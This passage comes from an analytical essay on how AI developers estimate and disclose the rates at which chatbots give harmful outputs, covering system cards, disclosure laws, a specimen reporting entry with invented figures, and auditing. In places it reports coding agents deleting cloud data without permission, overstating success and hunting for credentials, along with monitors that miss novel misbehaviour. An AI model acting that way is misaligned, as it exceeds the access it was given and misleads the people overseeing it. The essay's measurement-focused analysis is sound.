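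The two significant changes are also less certain than they look. OpenAI called a change significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories. If it had tested ten categories in which nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm would have been up to 65%.

All three forecasts are model-level rates for users who share their data, and the GPT-5.6 forecast also excludes conversations with images or other media. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI calls the procedure experimental and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. For example, it suspects that removing personal details from conversations led its grader to flag true statements as fabricated. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that its automatic labels may be imprecise, particularly for rare behavior.

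When OpenAI replayed conversations from GPT-5.5 using the same model, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for deception and other misaligned behavior. These figures include only error from the simulation, not error from changes in what users ask.

A full check would compare the forecast for GPT-5.5 with the model's actual rate after release. OpenAI says it can't do this fairly because its procedure has changed too much since the GPT-5.5 card, and it promises to prioritize such checks in future cards. The improvements may well be worthwhile, but if the company changes its procedure with every release, readers will never learn whether its published forecasts were right.

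The GPT-5.6 card includes an estimated rate of unacceptable answers about mental health, which the October 2025 announcement lacked. The rate is 0.02%, twice the estimated share of messages that showed signs of psychosis or mania. If both figures covered the same situations, there would be more bad answers than messages, which is impossible. But the category for answers probably covers more. In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI defined it to include isolated delusions, which the estimate for messages excluded. The dates, users and graders also differ. Dividing one figure by the other would not give the share of distressed users who receive a bad answer.

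### From chat to coding agents

The GPT-6 Astra card from September 2026 lists only one deployment simulation, which covers coding tasks by OpenAI's own employees. It has no forecast for ordinary ChatGPT use. For forbidden content in chats, the card gives scores on difficult prompts, as do two later OpenAI documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). None of these documents gives a forecast harassment rate for Astra, although one is available for its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

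The coding simulation does produce a rate, but it depends heavily on how serious an action must be to count. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.063% of Astra's tasks, about 1 in 1,600, for behavior that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. It flagged 13.62% of the same tasks, about 1 in 7, for less serious problems, such as overstating success.

Astra received fewer flags overall than GPT-5.6 Sol at both levels of severity, but OpenAI reports that it received more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. Someone deciding whether to let Astra work near sensitive systems might care more about that category than about the total.

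These rates can't be compared across cards either. In April, OpenAI gave a rate of 0.01% for serious misbehavior by GPT-5.5. In September, it gave 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol, more than ten times as much. Part of the increase is probably real, since the GPT-5.6 card reports more serious misbehavior than with GPT-5.5 in a direct comparison. But OpenAI also replayed different tasks, revised its severity levels and expanded its list of misbehavior categories from six to eleven.

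The GPT-5.5 card is unusually detailed about its grader. OpenAI ran the grader ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that people had labeled as serious misbehavior, and it caught 97.6% of them on average. It caught 69% of 63 borderline transcripts. Even if it had caught all 21 clear cases every time, a sample that small would be compatible with a true recall of about 87%.

OpenAI also tested whether the monitor would detect kinds of misbehavior that its instructions didn't describe, by removing the description of each known kind in turn and running the monitor again. The monitor still rated fewer than half of the serious cases as serious, although it gave 95% of them at least the next rating down. At the time, OpenAI's reviewers mainly read transcripts with the two highest ratings, so they could have missed many cases of a new kind. A published rate of serious misbehavior could also be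 too low if the monitor underrates new kinds.

OpenAI also publishes individual cases. In September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Such reports can explain how a failure happened, which a percentage can't, but like other incident reports, they don't show how often such failures happen.

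### What other developers publish

Anthropic has published a study by Sharma and colleagues that gives one of the few rates based on a large sample of real conversations. They estimated that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. The rate was about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder potential appeared in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. As with Astra's coding tasks, the rate depends mainly on the threshold the researchers chose.

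Sharma and colleagues found much higher rates in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships. They also found that the potential for such distortion increased over time in conversations that users rated. The model may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters or to rate those conversations. Users tended to rate conversations with more potential for distortion more favorably, so complaints would be a poor way to find them.

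The study does not give a harm rate for a particular Claude model, because it covers what users brought to Claude as well as how Claude responded. Anthropic's system cards compare models, but mostly on test requests, by reporting the share of harmful requests that receive a harmless answer. These results have the same limitation as OpenAI's scores on difficult prompts.

Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gives automated content-safety results as changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the earlier model's failure rate, a reader can't tell how often either model fails, even on the test. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 gives the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Meta's prevalence reports cover what people see on Facebook and Instagram, so they don't measure how often its chatbot gives harmful answers in private chats.

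The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers out of 100 on how much they disclose, suggests a wider problem. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. Developers were especially secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models. An outsider would need the information about use to estimate the distribution of prompts.

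### What the laws require

Several laws require companies to disclose safety information, but the five in the table don't ask for a model's harm rate in real use.

| Law | Main disclosure relevant to harm | Type |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation, along with numbers of notices and moderation decisions | Rate for the moderation tool; counts |
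| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Incident report |
| California SB 243 | Yearly number of referrals to crisis services | Count |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Incident report |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit of large developers | Audit |

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries such as social platforms and search engines. Article 15 requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and "the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation at least once a year, though most small companies are exempt. Article 42 requires the largest services to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language, which could reveal that a tool works well in English but badly in Maltese. Because these figures cover only moderation errors, a platform can report them without revealing how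 much harmful content its users see.

The Act also doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia point out that the usual definition, the share of all decisions that are correct, means little when violations are rare. A filter that never flagged anything would miss every harmful answer from the invented assistant but still be 99.9998% accurate, because only 2.1 answers per million are harmful. Wei and colleagues argue that the law's purpose supports reporting two other figures, the share of flagged items that break the rules and the share of violations the tool catches. With both figures and the number of items flagged, an outsider could estimate the total number of violations.

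California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The largest of these developers must also publish a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

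The law defines these incidents narrowly, including harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They also include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If a chatbot gave dangerous self-harm advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, this would probably not qualify, however high the harm rate. An absence of reported incidents would therefore provide little information about common harms.

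SB 243 deals with one of those common harms. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. From July 2027, their operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts.

The number of referrals could easily mislead. Suppose 10,000 users express suicidal thoughts to each of two companion chatbots. The first recognizes 9,000 of them and refers each one to a crisis service once, while the second recognizes and refers only 3,000. The second chatbot misses 7,000 users, compared with 1,000 for the first, but its operator will report a third as many referrals, which could look like evidence of fewer users in crisis. To tell whether a lower count reflects fewer users in crisis or more missed ones, the state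 would need an estimate of how many each chatbot missed.

From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, as SB 53 does. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than SB 53's, which gives officials earlier warning, but they still can't calculate the rate of harmful outputs from incident reports alone.

Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors can examine internal records, so they could in principle check how a company samples its traffic and tests its graders. How much the audits would reveal about harm depends on what the auditors examine. Ernst & Young's audit of Meta's prevalence figures covered the calculations but not whether reviewers had labeled the content correctly, and an audit of a chatbot developer could omit the same check.

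## What would a defensible public number contain?

A published harm rate is useful only if readers can tell what it counts, how the developer measured it and how wrong it might be. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called for this kind of disclosure in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They asked companies to explain how they define and detect each kind of harm, report how often users encountered it, and analyze how well enforcement and safeguards work. They argued that companies could afford this because estimating a frequency takes only a small sample. A small sample is enough for common failures such as wrong legal advice, but even 200,000 messages to the invented assistant would usually yield no harmful output.

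Companies have made little progress on reporting frequencies since then. For its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, the nonprofit Partnership on AI reviewed 13 organizations and found that they report child sexual abuse material but that the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, the group asks developers to share usage data, incidents and policy violations. Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards include forecasts of misbehavior and, later, the measured outcomes.

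These proposals mostly cover what to report, but other people can check a rate only if they also know how the sampling and grading were done. Known sources of error, rather than an existing standard, justify including most of those details.

### What counts as harm, and per what?

An entry should begin with the written rule for what counts as harmful, its version number, and examples of outputs that do and don't count. Otherwise, a company could halve its rate by narrowing the rule without readers knowing. The entry should also separate severe cases from milder ones, because the threshold can affect the rate more than the model does, as it did for GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks. If the entry covers several categories, it needs a total that counts each answer once. OpenAI notes that some messages in its mental health estimates show signs of more than one type of risk, so adding the categories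 would count those messages more than once.

The choice of denominator can change a rate just as much. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives the example of AI in hospitals, where harm could be counted per model output, per AI-assisted decision or per patient encounter. One hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injury gives a far lower rate per output than per stay. A chatbot developer can avoid this ambiguity by publishing its total numbers of messages, conversations and users.

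Those totals would help outsiders even if the developer published nothing else. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to turn incident counts into rates by using proxies for the amount of use, and it uses Google search trends to adjust for changes in public attention. A related paper, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), aims to show whether a rising count reflects more harm, wider use or more media interest. With real usage figures, researchers would not have to guess the denominator of these rates.

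A sample of messages doesn't directly show how many people received harmful answers, since one person may have received several. To correct for this, the developer can grade everything else that each affected user received that week. If a user received five harmful answers, each one in the sample then adds one fifth of a person to the count.

Some harms develop over many messages, so counting harmful messages would miss them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that dependency and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone reports. To measure such harms, the developer would have to follow users over weeks or months and report a rate per user.

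### What the sample covers

The entry should list the products and languages it covers and say what share of all messages it leaves out. Readers need that share to work out how much the excluded messages could change the overall rate. Suppose the invented assistant's billion weekly messages exclude another 150 million from business accounts, temporary chats and outside developers' software. If the harm rate in the excluded messages were ten times as high, a rate of 2.6 per million in the covered traffic would become about 5.6 per million overall.

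A developer should publish both the model-level and the system-level rate. The gap between them shows how much the filters reduce harmful outputs, which matters to anyone who uses the model without those filters.

Readers also need the number of outputs graded and the number found harmful, so they can recalculate the interval. If the developer sampled risky messages more heavily, it should give both counts for each group, because a single total can make ordinary traffic look better measured than it is. The entry should also give the grader's recall, its false positive rate and the source of the test cases.

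Finally, an entry needs exact dates, the model and filter versions, and a record of changes in method. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* describes a useful procedure for corrections. When Meta finds a meaningful error in its published figures, it describes the problem, names the affected periods and restates the old figures where feasible. If a developer changes its definition or grader, it could also run the old and new versions on the same sample and publish both results.

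### Two rates and a scored forecast

The entry needs to report one rate on actual traffic and another on a reference mix. A surge in attacks raises the first rate but not the second, so readers need both to see the surge and avoid blaming the model for it.

Each entry should also compare the forecast made before release with the measured rate, so that readers know how cautiously to treat the next forecast. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional dependence in 10.6 of every 100,000 answers, but the measured rate was 32.1.

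The forecast and the figures it will be compared with have to be on record before anyone sees the outcome, so that readers can see any later correction. Among other mistakes, Williams and colleagues corrected a copying error that had put GPT-5.2's registered rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

### A specimen entry

Suppose the developer of the invented assistant releases the new model, which gives harmful answers to 1 in 200 adversarial messages, during the surge that raised such messages to 0.03% of traffic. The developer has also added the filter that stops 99% of harmful answers to ordinary and sensitive messages but only half of those to adversarial ones. A model grades 100 million of the week's billion messages, and people read every answer it flags. All figures are invented, and the intervals are 95% intervals.

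| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | Answers that break the harm policy, version 4 (published with borderline examples); "severe" means likely to contribute to serious injury |
| Period and versions | November 2–8, 2026; model 2.0, filter 1.0 |
| Coverage | Consumer app, all languages; 1 billion messages from 50 million users |
| Exclusions | Business accounts, temporary chats, outside developers' software; 13% of all messages |
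| Sample | 100 million messages, drawn uniformly |
| Grading | 10,233 answers flagged by the model, 233 confirmed by people |
| Grader's recall | 90% (270 of 300 harmful answers found without the grader's help) |
| Reviewers' false alarms | None confirmed among 3,000 harmless test cases |
| Model-level rate, actual traffic | 2.59 per million messages (2.24–2.94) |
| System-level rate, actual traffic | 0.76 per million (0.57–0.94) |
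| Model-level rate, reference mix | 1.59 per million (1.35–1.83) |
| System-level rate, reference mix | 0.26 per million (0.20–0.32) |
| Severe cases, model-level | 0.16 per million (0.09–0.26) |
| People who received harmful answers | About 160 (120–200), or 3.2 per million users |
| Ordinary messages, system-level | None found in 99 million; rate below 0.034 per million |
| Forecast before release, model-level | 1.59 per million; actual rate 63% higher |
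| Changes since last entry | New model and filter; same definition and grader |

The 233 confirmed cases are about 90% of the harmful answers in the sample, so the developer divides by 0.9 to get 259 harmful answers in 100 million, or 2.59 per million. The interval allows for sampling error and uncertainty about the grader's recall. Reviewers could still have confirmed a few false alarms. By the rule of three, based on the 3,000 test cases, they would wrongly confirm at most about 0.1% of harmless flags, which would add roughly 0.1 per million to the estimate.

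The system-level rate comes from the 68 confirmed answers that got past the filter. It assumes that the grader also catches 90% of the harmful answers the filter misses, which is optimistic if the two programs tend to miss the same kinds of answers.

The reference mix here is the assistant's original traffic, in which 0.01% of messages are adversarial. The model's rate on that mix matched the forecast, so the forecast error came from the surge, not from misjudging the model. Both rates are needed to show this.

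For ordinary messages, the sample contained no harmful answer that got past the filter. The developer should not print "0%" or "none observed" alone. It should print the number of messages checked and an upper bound, which is about

3 / (recall × n).

With 90% recall and 99 million messages, the upper bound is 0.034 per million. The bound is conservative, since the true rate in the example is 0.001 per million, but the data can support it.

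Grading 100 million answers a week would be expensive. By grading 10 million instead, the developer would find about 23 harmful answers and could report a model-level rate between 1.6 and 3.8 per million. The public would still learn far more than it knows about any current chatbot. Automatic grading has also made regular measurement cheaper. Pinterest reports in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that replacing human-only review with a language model cut costs more than tenfold and delays about fifteenfold, at comparable quality.

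### Harms too rare to count

This format fails for the gravest harms, because even a search that finds nothing can leave room for too many cases to be reassuring. Suppose the developer searches its 100 million messages for usable instructions for a biological weapon and finds none. With 90% recall, the rate is below 33 per billion, which would still allow 33 cases a week.

The developer has better evidence from red-teaming, but it answers a different question. An honest statement would keep three figures apart:

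| Figure | Invented value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in actual traffic | Below 33 per billion messages | No cases in 100 million messages |
| Chance that a serious attack succeeds | Below 0.5% | No successes in 600 independent attacks on the finished product |
| Serious attacks per week | Between 1 and 100 | Banned accounts and expert judgment |

Multiplying the last two gives an upper limit between 0.005 and 0.5 successes a week, or one every four years to one every two weeks. The whole range comes from the guess about how often people attack. If the developer published only the product, readers could not tell whether a lower figure next year reflected a safer model or a more optimistic guess. With separate figures, a reader who disagrees with the guess can substitute their own.

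The 0.5% limit also depends on what counts as an attack. If each tester spent a day on one attack, the limit applies to a day's effort, not a single message. It covers only attackers no more skilled than the testers. It also means little unless the same testers could break a model known to be unsafe.

### Objections to publishing

Measuring the rate requires people to read private conversations, though in the specimen they read only about one message in 100,000. Williams and colleagues automatically removed identifying details before their analysis and published only totals, which reveal almost nothing about individuals. A very detailed breakdown could reveal more, such as a single severe self-harm case in a particular week in a language with few users. The developer can avoid this by combining small groups or reporting them over longer periods. It can also leave temporary chats unread, provided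 it reports their share of traffic.

A second worry is that the figures would help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could be useful to malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. An attacker couldn't learn what to type from an overall rate, but might from success rates for particular techniques. A high success rate for adversarial messages would at least encourage people to keep trying. The developer could give these details to an auditor and publish only the overall rate. For the gravest harms, it could state only that the success rate is below a fixed threshold.

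Companies that look harder for harm may also appear worse. If a rival with identical traffic and an equally safe model used a grader with 45% recall, it would confirm 1.17 cases per million instead of 2.33. Correcting for recall removes this advantage only if the rival has measured its recall properly, so the upper limit on the true rate should be calculated from the lowest plausible recall. A developer whose grader caught nine of ten harmful test answers could rule out only a recall below about 55%, so 2.33 confirmed cases per million could mean a true rate of 4.2. If the grader caught 270 of 300, the same calculation would give 2.7. The larger test therefore lowers the upper limit, which is the figure critics are most likely to quote.

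Voluntary publication biases what gets reported. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, warns that companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company", according to Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*. A fixed list of categories and a fixed schedule would prevent a company from publishing only in good quarters. Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to resist publishing because it could hurt their reputations, and concluded that lawmakers should require the reports if companies would not publish them voluntarily. A requirement that applied to every company would also keep the first to publish from being the only one with a bad number.

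Fixing definitions and reference mixes before the results are known makes them harder to manipulate, but a developer could still cheat when sorting messages into kinds. Suppose that in the specimen week it moved every sensitive message that had received a harmful answer into the adversarial group. The model-level rate would fall from 1.59 to 0.93 per million without any change in the answers, because the adversarial group has a fixed weight of 0.01% in the reference mix. The developer should sort messages by the prompt alone, before anyone grades the answer, and an auditor should check that it did.

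Even honestly reported figures will produce unfair comparisons. Journalists will rank companies by whatever numbers exist, and a warning in a footnote won't stop them. It would be more effective for every company to publish one figure designed for comparison, using the same definition, grader and reference mix. The comparison would still be inexact, because one company's "sensitive" messages may be harder to handle safely than another's.

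An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose a language with 1 million of the assistant's weekly messages has a harm rate 50 times the average, about 130 per million. The overall model-level rate would rise only from 2.59 to 2.72 per million, well within the interval. But the sample would include about 100,000 messages in that language and about 12 confirmed harmful answers, enough for a breakdown by language to reveal the problem. Santoro calls for hospital figures broken down by race, gender and insurance status for this reason. A chatbot developer usually knows a message's language but not the user's race, and collecting data on race would raise the privacy objection again. Breakdowns by language and age group are a practical minimum, with extra sampling for groups too small to measure otherwise.

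### Who could check the figures?

An auditor of the process can check whether the developer followed its stated method. Meta says it calculates each metric at least twice, using separate programs, and investigates differences above 0.1%. A check like this could catch a copying error such as the one in GPT-5.2's registered rate, but it would not catch wrong labels, because both programs would use the same labels.

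An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can question the labels and the choice of method. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, which can remove important evidence. In the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of AI research and not harm rates, METR could freely share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

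A committee of the British Parliament then asked for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy might justify withholding the material from the public but not from a committee that would keep it confidential. A harm rate should be easier to share than research methods, although companies may consider their traffic figures sensitive too.

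OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Reviewing internal tests could show whether a grader works, but checking a harm rate would also require samples of real traffic.

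*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further, proposing that outside auditors have secure access to non-public information and keep evaluating a company's systems over time. It notes that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use such information.

A regulator with legal access to the logs would depend less on the company's consent and could check the measurement without repeating all of it. In the specimen, reviewers rejected 10,000 of the model's flags. If they had wrongly rejected 500 of them, the true model-level rate would be about 8 per million instead of 2.59. A regulator who reread 1,000 randomly chosen rejected flags would find about 50 of these mistakes. The regulator would also need to compare the log with independent records, such as server counts, to make sure no traffic was missing. Government access to private chats carries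 its own privacy risks, which the regulator could reduce by reading a small sample, with names removed, on the company's premises.

Outside researchers can use a shared test set without the company's permission, but they can't verify a rate as low as the one in the specimen, because even 100,000 replays of WildChat conversations would be too few to reveal failures that rare. For more common failures, a shared set lets anyone give every company's model the same prompts and grade the answers the same way. Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to measure how well public chats predict their own private rates, and call for newer collections with more tool use. Whoever maintains such a collection should keep part of it secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model on the test prompts and improve its score without making real use any safer.
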